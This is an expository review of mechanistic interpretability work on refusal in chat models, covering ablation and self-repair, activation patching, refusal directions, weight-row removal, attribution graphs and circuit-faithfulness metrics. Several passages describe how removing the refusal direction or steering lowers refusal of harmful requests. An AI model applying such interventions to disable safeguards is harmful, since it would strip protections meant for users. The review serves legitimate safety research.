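The main objection to ablation is that the rest of the model can make up for the missing part, so a circuit that causes refusal in the intact model might look unimportant when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this self-repair in an older language model and warned that the damage from ablating a component is a poor guide to its role in the intact network.

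Suppose a set of main neurons adds 4 points to a refusal score, and a backup set adds 3 points, but only when the main neurons are missing.

| Ablated | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| Main neurons | 3 |
| Backup neurons | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

When each group is removed separately, the main neurons appear to contribute 1 point and the backups nothing, although together they account for the whole score. Comparing with a matched control doesn't fix this, because it corrects for damage unrelated to the circuit but not for the backups compensating when the main neurons are removed.

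A large fall in refusals, well beyond the control's, is good evidence that the neurons matter, but a small fall could mean either that they don't matter or that something else took over their role.

Training can make such repair more likely. *NeuronGuard* (2026) trains a model to refuse while its most important refusal neurons are set to zero, then finds the new most important neurons and repeats the process, which spreads refusal over more and more neurons. The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) made four models much more robust to ablation of their refusal neurons, but ablating those neurons also reduced accuracy on harmless tasks more in the trained models. How much ablation reduces refusals therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and a result from one chat model may not hold for another.

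### Ablating the backups too

One answer to the objection is to remove the backups along with the main components. Gong, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main name-copying heads and eight backups. Ablating the three main heads lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

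Their method also finds backups that nobody has identified. For each remaining head, they measure how much ablating it changes the model's output, once with the main heads working and once without them:

Backup score = size of the effect with the main heads ablated − size of the effect with them intact

In the invented refusal example, the backup neurons have no effect while the main neurons are present but lower the score by 3 once the main neurons are gone, so they would rank highly. A component with the same effect in both cases would get zero on this ranking measure, however important it is.

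A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, where chance is 50%. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads that damaged the model about as much. The known backups then ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, so damage alone doesn't explain the 94%.

They also confirmed that the backup heads compensate for the ablated main heads. With the main heads ablated, they froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that these couldn't respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, although the results for random heads varied a lot.

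These controls are important because a joint ablation can cause extra damage through compounding errors even when there are no backups, just as removing several layers can. The method's results were also weaker beyond this well-known circuit. In tests on other sets of heads, the backup score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Li and colleagues applied a version of this idea to refusal. After confirming a first set of neurons, they held those neurons at their average activation on safe requests and searched again, completing three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38–78% of the final set.

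They interpret the later neurons as backups. Some may instead have narrowly missed the threshold the first time or been left out of the 500 candidates tested. Comparing each neuron's effect before and after ablating the first set, as Gong and colleagues do, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many "backup" components are active all along and counteract the component that the experimenter removes. Ablation takes away what they were responding to, so they counteract less, which makes them look as if they had switched on to compensate for the loss.

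To test this, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used true statements paired with false ones that differ in one detail, and asked four chat models to label each as true or false. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Setting such a neuron to a value *v* gives a dose:

λ = 2(midpoint − *v*) / Δ

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 keeps the neuron's normal activation, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 sets it to its activation on the partner statement.

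The same scale could apply to refusal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a harmful request and 1 on its harmless partner. The midpoint is then 3.5, and Δ is −5.

| Intervention | Value | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Set to the midpoint | 3.5 | 0 |
| Copy from the harmless request | 1 | −1 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −1.4 |
| Double | 12 | +3.4 |

Zero ablation goes slightly past the harmless value here. If the neuron's activation on the harmless request were 5 instead of 1, setting it to zero would be a dose of −11, far outside the range the two requests produce. Setting the same neurons to zero on every request therefore gives a different dose each time.

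The table also suggests a partial explanation for why doubling neurons' activations harms the text more than zeroing them, a question Nous Research leaves open. Zero is often close to values that a neuron takes on ordinary text, while twice its activation on a harmful request may be a value it never takes.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components in later layers contributed to the right answer at each dose. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

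E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the main neuron carries no information about the answer, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that neuron. A component with positive γ passes the signal on, and the paper calls one with negative γ a counterweight.

For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +3 at a dose of −1. Although γ is −2 throughout, the component opposes the answer in the intact model and supports it in the ablated one, so an experimenter who compared only those two models might conclude that it had switched on.

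Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only past a threshold would not fit such a line. The law also held for seven of the ten heads tested in the Mary-and-John circuit, and all seven were counterweights. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses levelled off, so the line describes only the range between the two natural activations.

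If refusal works this way, an ablation reduces it in two ways, by removing the neurons' own push towards refusal and by releasing whatever was holding refusal back. An experimenter could estimate the two effects separately by testing several doses, but not from a single ablation.

It is far from certain that the law applies to refusals. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied true-or-false answers, scored at one token, and a refusal is much longer. Herring and colleagues reduced the activations of the neurons they studied in steps, and the average refusal rate fell steadily. But they scaled every activation by the same factor instead of using the difference between paired requests, and they measured only the final refusal rate, so we can't tell from their curve whether counterweights were acting.

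## Adding the component's activity to a run that lacks it

Ablating a component shows whether refusal depends on it. The opposite experiment starts with a run in which the model would not refuse, such as one on a harmless request, and adds the activity the component has when the model refuses. If the model now refuses, the added activity was sufficient to cause the refusal. The rest of the model keeps running throughout, as it does when only the component is ablated.

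### Two senses of "sufficient"

Complement ablation tests whether a circuit is sufficient alone, with everything else disabled. Adding the circuit's activity tests whether it is sufficient in a working model, which is a weaker claim because the rest of the model can do most of the computation. Similarly, flipping a switch is sufficient to light a room only if the bulb, the wiring and the power supply all work.

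Most people studying refusal probably care about the weaker claim. Someone can attribute refusal to a few hundred neurons without believing that those neurons could process a request and generate an apology on their own.

One way to add activity is to copy it from another run by activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Noising copies them the other way, and tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. (Doubling a neuron's activation, as Herring and colleagues did, isn't quite the same as denoising, because a neuron that is silent in the run stays silent.)

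They give a toy example that shows how much the weaker claim can leave out. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If an experimenter copies the neuron's activation into a run on random words, the model writes "Prize" there too. The head seems unnecessary only because the copied activation already includes the head's effect from the "Nobel Peace" run.

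The same could happen with refusal. Activity copied from neurons near the end of the model, during a run on a harmful request, may carry the result of harm detection in earlier layers. If the copy causes a refusal, that doesn't show that those late neurons can detect harm themselves.

In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer would always transfer the model's next token, whatever the mechanism. A successful patch is therefore informative only if it involves few components and a matched control fails. A convenient way to score it is:

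Recovery = (score after patching − score before) / (score of the source run − score before)

This is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it transfers the whole behaviour.

### Copying neurons from an aligned model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, extended patching from single words to whole replies. They used three versions each of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: the base model, a version tuned on conversations, and an "aligned" version that they trained further to prefer harmless replies.

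To choose the neurons, they ran the tuned and aligned versions on the same text and ranked every neuron by how much its activation differed between the two. They then applied a procedure called dynamic activation patching, which repeats three steps for every token of the reply:

1. Run the aligned version on the prompt and the reply so far, and record the chosen neurons' activations.
2. Run the unaligned version on the same text, with the recorded activations in place of its own.
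3. Add the token that the unaligned version predicts to the reply.

The unaligned version generates the reply, using activations copied from the aligned version for the chosen neurons only. The copying is repeated at every token because the effect of a single patch at the start might fade before the reply is finished.

Chen and colleagues scored the replies with a cost model, a separate network that gives lower scores to safer text. The table shows the average scores on one set of test questions after they copied the 20,000 highest-ranked neurons. The last column gives the result of applying the recovery formula to their scores.

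| Model | Version receiving the neurons | Before | After | Aligned version | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 67% |
| Llama 2 7B | Tuned | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | −1.6 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 1.1 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 7B | Tuned | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

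Copying the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5, so incoherent output doesn't explain why the patched models were safer.

The paper reports a recovery of over 90% for the tuned versions. For Gemma, that figure appears to come from dividing one raw score by the other (12.6 / 13.6 = 93%), but by that measure the tuned version was already at 60% before any patching. The share of the gap that patching closes is a fairer measure. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, patching closed between 71% and 82% of the gap for the three tuned versions.

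The 20,000 neurons are between 2.9% and 5.7% of each model's total, which is sparse but not tiny. Mistral 7B has exactly as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, so Herring and colleagues' method would select 459 of them, and 20,000 is about 44 times that number. The experiment also measures harm, not refusal, so a reply that changed the subject could score well without refusing.

A more serious limitation is how Chen and colleagues trained the aligned versions. Their method learns only factors that rescale neuron activations and leaves the attention weights unchanged. All the differences between the tuned and aligned versions therefore pass through the neurons, so copying every neuron's activity would reproduce the aligned version exactly. The finding that about 5% of the neurons account for most of the effect is still interesting. But developers usually update all of a model's weights, including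 attention, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how that would affect the neurons they found.

Patching can also show, as ablation can't, that the same neurons can promote either safety or helpfulness, depending on how active they are. Chen and colleagues trained another version of each model to be helpful, and found that about 15,000 of its most affected neurons were also among the safety neurons. Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-trained Llama 2 into the helpful one made the replies safer but less helpful, and copying them in the other direction had the opposite effect. It would therefore be misleading to describe them as neurons "for" safety.

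### Adding the refusal direction

The component can also be a direction in the residual stream rather than a set of neurons. Arditi and colleagues tested a refusal direction, *r*, in chat models released by 2024 with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed *r* by subtracting the average residual stream for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at one layer and at one of the tokens that the chat format places after the request. Then they ran the model on a harmless request and added *r* to the residual stream at that layer, at every token. At the token where they had measured the averages, this shifts the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones.

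The test used 100 harmless instructions, which the models don't normally refuse. With the vector added, the models refused them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The reply to the yoga question has at least two explanations. The vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous and therefore refuse. Or it may have triggered the opening "I am unable to", after which the model made up a plausible reason. A refusal rate can't distinguish between these, and Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of the direction remains unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". Later work suggests that a model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request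 and another for refusal at the tokens after it.

Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction during runs on harmful requests, which lowered refusal rates. They conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They left the rest of the model running, so the direction was sufficient within a working model.

They chose the vector partly for its ability to induce refusal. They computed a candidate for every layer and every token after the request, tested the candidates on a small set of validation prompts, and kept the one that best removed and induced refusal while changing little else. They used different prompts for the final results, so the effect isn't an accident of the validation set. But because they selected the vector this way, the result is, in their words, more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

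A 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, which *Minionese* also summarises, found cones containing infinitely many directions that can each control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for requests that the model couldn't carry out. Yet adding any of the 11 produced a similar trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones. Ablating one direction, however, left other components of refusal in place. An experimenter who only added directions might therefore have concluded that all 11 were the same mechanism.

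### Causing refusal by removing something

Eswar and colleagues made models refuse without adding anything, by setting some rows of their weight matrices to zero. They chose rows that push a model towards compliance on harmful requests but have little effect on matched harmless ones. To find these rows, they scored each reply by how much the model favoured openings like "Unfortunately" over openings like "Sure", and estimated every row's contribution to that score. They also penalised rows that matter for ordinary text.

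The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 500 harmful requests of each kind. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen rows from each layer, and its figures are averages over three attempts.

| Kind of request | Rows removed | Refusals, chosen rows removed | Refusals, random rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
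| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The intact model refused about 49% of the hateful requests and 2% of the legal ones. For hateful requests, random damage lowered the refusal rate and the chosen rows raised it, so general damage is a poor explanation for the increase. The rates for the chosen rows are somewhat inflated because each is the best of 36 combinations of settings that met limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless requests. Neighbouring settings typically gave rates within 10 to 20 points of the best.

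The two ranking methods that worked for hate and crime were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through the layers. The top 1% of rows from each method overlapped by only 3–6%, measured as the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on either. Random lists would overlap by about 0.5%, so the overlap was above chance, but not by much. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their rows are sufficient and specific, but explicitly not that they are necessary.

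These rows promote compliance in the intact model, so it would also be a mistake to call them refusal rows. Whatever produces the refusal is still in the model after the edit. The experiment shows that removing the rows is sufficient to cause refusal, which is evidence about what suppresses refusal.

The edits for hate and crime also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound harmful, from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and lowered accuracy on maths word problems by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal requests, most of the edits removed around 10% of the rows. Perplexity reached 40 to 52 and maths accuracy dropped to zero, so those refusals come from a badly damaged model. Eswar and colleagues also chose the rows by their effect on refusal openings and then counted refusals with a classifier that is sensitive to the same wording, so the classifier may have counted responses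 that only sounded like refusals. They argue against this because refusals also rose on a separate benchmark covering 45 kinds of harm, but the same classifier could make the same error there.

### One feature among 30 million

The experiments so far used models whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, each of which is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to a particular word of a reply and drew the result as an "attribution graph". Because the graph describes the second network, they tested its predictions by intervening on the original model.

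"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the first word of a refusal, which is usually "I". Features for specific dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which promote the refusal. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, though it will advertise either product separately.

Another experiment used a disguised request that the model partly answered before objecting. The graph suggested that the model had recognised the dangerous object but had not recognised that the user wanted to make one. Early in the reply, Lindsey and colleagues therefore switched on a single feature for making the object, at ten times the level it later reached by itself. This activated the "harmful request" features, and the model could then refuse immediately. For comparison, they tried features that respond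 to the object in general, at a range of strengths, but these never raised the probability of an immediate refusal above 6%.

This is striking evidence that one feature out of 30 million can be sufficient to cause a refusal in a working model. But the model's attention heads had to be free to respond to the change. When the experimenters held attention at its original pattern, the same feature at the same strength did not cause a refusal. By contrast, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that freezing attention scores weakened refusal vectors by only 8.75%, so how much of the model an added signal needs evidently depends on the signal.

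The method doesn't always work this well. The same model has features for unfamiliar names, which promote "can't answer" features and help make it decline questions about people it doesn't know. But switching them on didn't make it decline to name Michael Jordan's sport. Lindsey and colleagues had to make the interventions in this part of the study much stronger than the features' natural activity, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Across all the prompts they tried, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter.

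When asked about a name, the model seems to decline by default. The "can't answer" features are active for almost any question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that Karpathy didn't write. Strongly inhibiting the "known answer" features eventually made it decline instead. As with Eswar and colleagues' rows, refusal appeared when the experimenters removed what was suppressing it.

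The model can also reach a refusal by more than one route. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a similar request with the dangerous word spelled out letter by letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but the graph contained none of the features for making the object that had seemed essential before. The model also refused a harmless version of the request, about detecting the object, and the graph didn't show why. So the feature that was sufficient for refusal in one conversation wasn't necessary in a closely related one.

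### How close the run already was to refusing

Whether an added signal is enough to cause refusal also depends on the run that receives it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports an experiment on Gemma 2 2B with prompts that the model answers but comes close to refusing. Adding a single feature made the model refuse, and the refusals matched what the feature represented. For a question about laboratory work, for example, one feature that caused refusal represented infectious disease.

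Suppose a model refuses when an internal score exceeds 5. A borderline question scores 4.5, and a request for a cake recipe scores 0. Adding a feature that raises the score by 1 is enough to make the model refuse the borderline question but not the recipe request. If the experimenter reports only whether the model refused, the feature looks like the whole cause of the refusal, though it supplied less than a fifth of the score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem with all-or-nothing measures and prefer continuous ones for exploring which components matter.

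Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most, but this measure can rise even when a patch does little to promote refusal. Suppose that on a harmless request the logit of "Sorry" is 10 and that of "Sure" is 16, a difference of −6, and that on a harmful request the values are reversed, giving +6. A patch to the harmless run that merely damages the model might leave both at 11. The difference is then 0, and recovery is (0 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 50%, although the logit of "Sorry" rose by only 1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking each logit individually. For refusal, it also helps to generate the model's reply and read it.

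### Signals the model doesn't normally use

An added signal can also cause refusal in a way that never happens in the intact model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how patching along a single direction can do this by combining two unrelated properties of the model's activations.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both, but a later neuron would trigger a refusal if this coordinate rose above 0.3. The natural activations are then (1, 0) and (0, 0), and neither coordinate causes refusal in the intact model.

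An experimenter patches the diagonal direction, halfway between the two coordinate axes, from the harmful run into the harmless one. The harmless run's activation becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the model refuses because the second coordinate is above 0.3. The diagonal therefore looks like a refusal direction. But activation along it differs between the two kinds of request because the first coordinate differs, and patching it causes refusal by raising the second coordinate.

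This risk is greatest when a search chooses the direction for its effect on the output. Arditi and colleagues' candidate directions are differences between averages, which in this example would give (1, 0), and adding that direction would do nothing. Their experiment still departs from normal conditions because they measured the vector at one token and added it at all of them. The residual stream at the other tokens may therefore take values that it never takes on a harmful request. Lindsey and colleagues' feature, at ten times its natural activity, is even further from normal conditions.

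Copying the activations of whole neurons avoids the diagonal problem, since each neuron takes a value it had in another run. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a copied value may be incompatible with the rest of the run that receives it, and recommends patching unrelated components as a control.

### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a denoising result doesn't imply the corresponding noising result, or vice versa. Suppose one group of neurons, A, detects a dangerous topic and another, B, detects a request for instructions. The model might refuse only if both groups are active, or it might refuse if either is.

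| How the model refuses | A's activity copied into a harmless run | A's activity replaced in a refusing run |
|---|---|---|
| Only if A and B are both active | No refusal | Refusal disappears |
| If either A or B is active | Refusal appears | Refusal remains |

In the second row, both groups are active in the refusing run. An experimenter who only added activity would miss A in the first case, and one who only removed it would miss A in the second. The same is true of B.

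Now suppose that a later component, C, combines the two signals and passes the result on. In both cases, copying C's activity causes refusal and replacing it stops refusal. A component that passes both tests is therefore likely to be shared by the different routes to refusal, at least on the prompts tested, but it may play no part in recognising harm.

The refusal direction passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, so the evidence that it causes refusal is stronger than it would be for a direction that only induces refusal. Eswar and colleagues' rows have passed only a test of sufficiency. If many separate sets of rows can each produce refusal, it would be unsurprising for these rows to fail a test of necessity, and that failure wouldn't invalidate the sufficiency result.

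Passing both tests supports only a limited conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as their main example of claims that go beyond the evidence. In their view, a successful intervention justifies saying that changing this part of the model changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the part is "the" refusal mechanism or that it will control refusal on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's training). With the spelled-out request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, for example, a small change in wording was enough to make the model refuse by another route.

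## Replacing only the difference between refusing and complying

Complement ablation with zeros or broad averages fails for refusal because the model can no longer read the request or write a reply. An experimenter can limit this damage by taking the replacement values from a second run in which the model reads a similar request, or even the same one, and writes fluent text without refusing. The complement then keeps most of its normal activity and lacks only whatever made the model refuse. If the model still refuses, the circuit must have supplied the missing signal.

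Heimersheim and Nanda explain the idea with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Setting activations to zero removes information about the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Copying them from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version changes only the language.

For refusal, the obvious second run uses a harmless request with almost the same wording. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) paired a harmful question with a harmless one of the same structure, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched pairs are substantially harder to construct for natural requests than for templated tasks. Even with a good pair, the two replies soon diverge, so their tokens can't be matched up.

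Two studies from 2026 get around this by keeping the request the same and changing the model's internal state.

### The same request without the refusal signal

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from the model's refusal direction. At each token, the residual stream has a coordinate along this direction, a number that measures how far it points towards refusal.

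In the clean run, the model processes a harmful request as usual. In the corrupted run, it processes the same request with this coordinate set to zero at every layer. It still receives every word of the request, but it usually doesn't refuse. For any score *m*, a circuit then gets two ratings:

F = (*m*(circuit clean, rest corrupted) − *m*(all corrupted)) / (*m*(all clean) − *m*(all corrupted))

N = (*m*(all clean) − *m*(circuit corrupted, rest clean)) / (*m*(all clean) − *m*(all corrupted))

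F is the faithfulness ratio computed with the corrupted run instead of the fully ablated model. N is 1 minus completeness, so a good circuit scores close to 1 on both F and N.

The circuits consist of connections between attention and MLP components. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used EAP-IG to score each of the 260,956 connections that lead up to layer 15 by how much it contributes to the coordinate there. They took the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, just over 1%, and had the model reply to 64 harmful requests they hadn't used for scoring. They counted the refusals with the WildGuard classifier.

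| Connections in the circuit | Connections outside it | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 93.8% |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 6.3% |
| Clean | Corrupted | 95.3% |
| Corrupted | Clean | 20.3% |

The third row is the complement test, which works this time. With only the circuit clean, the model refused 61 of the 64 requests, compared with 60 when intact. If *m* is the refusal rate, F is (0.953 − 0.063) / (0.938 − 0.063) = 1.02 and N is (0.938 − 0.203) / (0.938 − 0.063) = 0.84. F exceeds 1 because of a single reply, so the excess isn't meaningful.

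The ratio is also much more stable here than in the tests that produced gibberish, because the clean and corrupted runs are 87.5 points apart. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, show what happens when the gap is small. On one multiple-choice question, the intact model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, which gave a faithfulness of 2.15. They propose a score that can't leave the range from 0 to 1:

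NDF = 1 − min(|*m*(clean) − *m*(circuit)| / |*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)|, 1)

On this measure, the multiple-choice circuit scores 0 and the Qwen refusal circuit scores 0.98. The hypothetical circuit that had a faithfulness of 5 because of gibberish would also score 0.

### Controls and a single coordinate

For the controls, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the log-odds that the reply begins with a typical refusal opening. The intact model averaged 4.943, or a probability of about 99.3%. Corrupting the 3,000 connections lowered the average to −9.734, or about 0.006%. Corrupting three random sets of the same size left the average between 4.55 and 4.70.

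As with neurons, a set that is just as active but doesn't affect the coordinate would be a stricter control than a random set.

They then kept the 3,000 connections corrupted and restored only the coordinate at layer 15, one dimension out of 3,584, at every token of the request. The score rose from −9.734 to 4.099, which recovers (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.7% to 97.6%. Restoring the whole residual stream at layer 15 recovered all of the loss, as expected, because all the corrupted connections come before that point.

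So these connections seem to affect refusal almost entirely through one number per token. The researchers report this recovery only for the log-odds, not for complete replies, so the evidence covers only the start of the reply.

The 3,000 connections were chosen by rank alone, so some of them may not lie on any complete path through the model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore built a second circuit in which every connection is on a path from the model's input to the layer-15 coordinate. It has 699 connections, 0.27% of the candidates, with an F of 98.84% and an N of 93.90%. These percentages measure how much of the coordinate the circuit rebuilds, not how often the model refuses. The refusal rates in the table are for the 3,000-connection set.

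### From the signal to the reply

The paper calls these 699 connections a reconstruction circuit because they rebuild the refusal coordinate after the experimenters remove it. A transmission circuit then links the coordinate to the words of the reply.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model away from refusal by shifting the residual stream along the refusal direction at layer 15, throughout the request and the reply. They then looked for a circuit of later connections that carried the effect. The circuit they found has 8,000 connections, about 4% of those available. They used a random circuit of the same size as a control.

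| Where the steering could take effect | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% |
| Everywhere | 3.1% |
| Only through the circuit | 9.4% |
| Only through the random circuit | 98.4% |
| Everywhere except the circuit | 98.4% |
| Everywhere except the random circuit | 7.8% |

The circuit accounts for nearly all of the steering's effect, and the steering has no effect without it. But steering against refusal is an artificial intervention, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say they haven't identified this as the unique circuit behind natural refusals.

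They come closest to a complement test of the whole model by joining the 699 early connections to 10,000 later ones, found separately by removing the refusal direction. With only these 10,699 connections clean and the rest corrupted, the model refused 90.6% of requests, compared with 98.4% when intact and 31.3% when fully corrupted. The circuit therefore kept 88% of the gap between the intact and fully corrupted models. A circuit of the same size from a single search over the whole model kept only 30%. A single search needed 21,605 connections to produce a connected circuit of similar faithfulness.

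The 31.3% is hard to reconcile with the fully corrupted model refusing only 6.3% of requests in the test of the 3,000 connections and none in another test with 16 requests. Small differences in procedure may explain this, but the corrupted model's refusal rate evidently varies too much to be a precise baseline.

Corrupting only the 10,699 connections lowered the refusal rate to 3.1%, but corrupting the rest of the model as well raised it to 31.3%. One possible explanation is that some of the other connections normally suppress refusal. With these rates, N would be (0.984 − 0.031) / (0.984 − 0.313) = 1.42.

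### Patching a whole reply

Scoring only the first token can misclassify a polite opening as a refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that copying activations into a harmless run sometimes made the model start with "I'm", which could begin "I'm sorry", but then continue with "happy".

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha extended patching to every token of the reply. They used three chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and steered them both ways, so that they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. The clean run is the steered model and the corrupted run is the same model without steering. The procedure has four steps:

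1. Generate a reply with steering and save the text.
2. Give the saved text to the model with and without steering, and record which next token each version prefers at every point.
3. Wherever the two disagree, take the logit of the steered version's choice minus the logit of the other version's choice.
4. Set every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value and measure how much of this difference remains.

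Suppose the saved reply begins with "I". The steered model might rank "cannot" highest as the next word, while the unsteered model ranks "would" highest. This point counts towards the score. If both models rank "the" highest a few words later, the method skips that point because it gives no information about steering. In a check of the method on Gemma 2 2B that used different scores, the two models' top choices differed at 40,473 of 153,896 points. The researchers also repeated the procedure with the roles reversed, using replies from the unsteered model.

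The shared text solves the problem of diverging replies, because both versions always continue the same words. The table shows how many connections the circuit needed to keep 85% of the steering effect, averaged over both kinds of request.

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Connections available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
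| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

The complement of the circuit had near-zero faithfulness at every size tested, so the steering has no other important pathway outside the circuit. In the two smaller models, random circuits twice as large kept less than 10% of the effect.

These models could also still write. Steering raised their perplexity on general text by 21% to 37%, which is small compared with the increases of several thousand percent that random pruning can cause.

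Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in the two smaller models with steering vectors from two training methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean identical). But the circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. This makes it less likely that the circuit is specific to one vector, although the researchers applied all the vectors at the same layer.

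One weakness, as in the one-word tests, is that the model never continues from its own output, because the saved reply supplies the correct text at every point. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu let their model write freely, and their transmission circuit still carried 93% of the steering effect.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, also look for components behind behaviours that extend over many tokens. According to Cheng and colleagues, this method ranks attention heads using pairs of different inputs in a model without steering.

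### What this means for a set of neurons

Both refusal studies treat each MLP as one unit, as the CodeLlama experiment did, rather than testing individual neurons. A circuit with 1% of the connections can therefore involve a large share of the model's neurons.

The same corrupted run could still be used to test neurons. An experimenter could give the 459 refusal neurons in Llama 3.1 8B their activations from a run in which the model refuses, and give every other neuron its activation from a run on the same request without the refusal signal. If the model refused, that would be evidence that the 459 neurons carry enough of the signal to cause refusal, but not that they can detect a harmful request on their own.

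A list of neurons may also cover only part of the mechanism, even if it contains every neuron that matters, because it leaves out the attention heads. Steering lost 64% of its effect when Cheng and colleagues kept the information that attention heads carry between tokens the same as it was without steering. Removing the steering vector from the input to the MLPs reduced the effect by 45%. These reductions overlap, so they don't show how much of the effect is due to each kind of component alone.

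### The contrast determines the circuit

Using a matched run makes the complement test workable by narrowing what it tests. Anything that works the same way in both runs stays on, even outside the circuit, so the search does not need to select it. The 3,000 connections are sufficient for refusal in a model that can already process and produce text, which is the weaker of the two senses of "sufficient".

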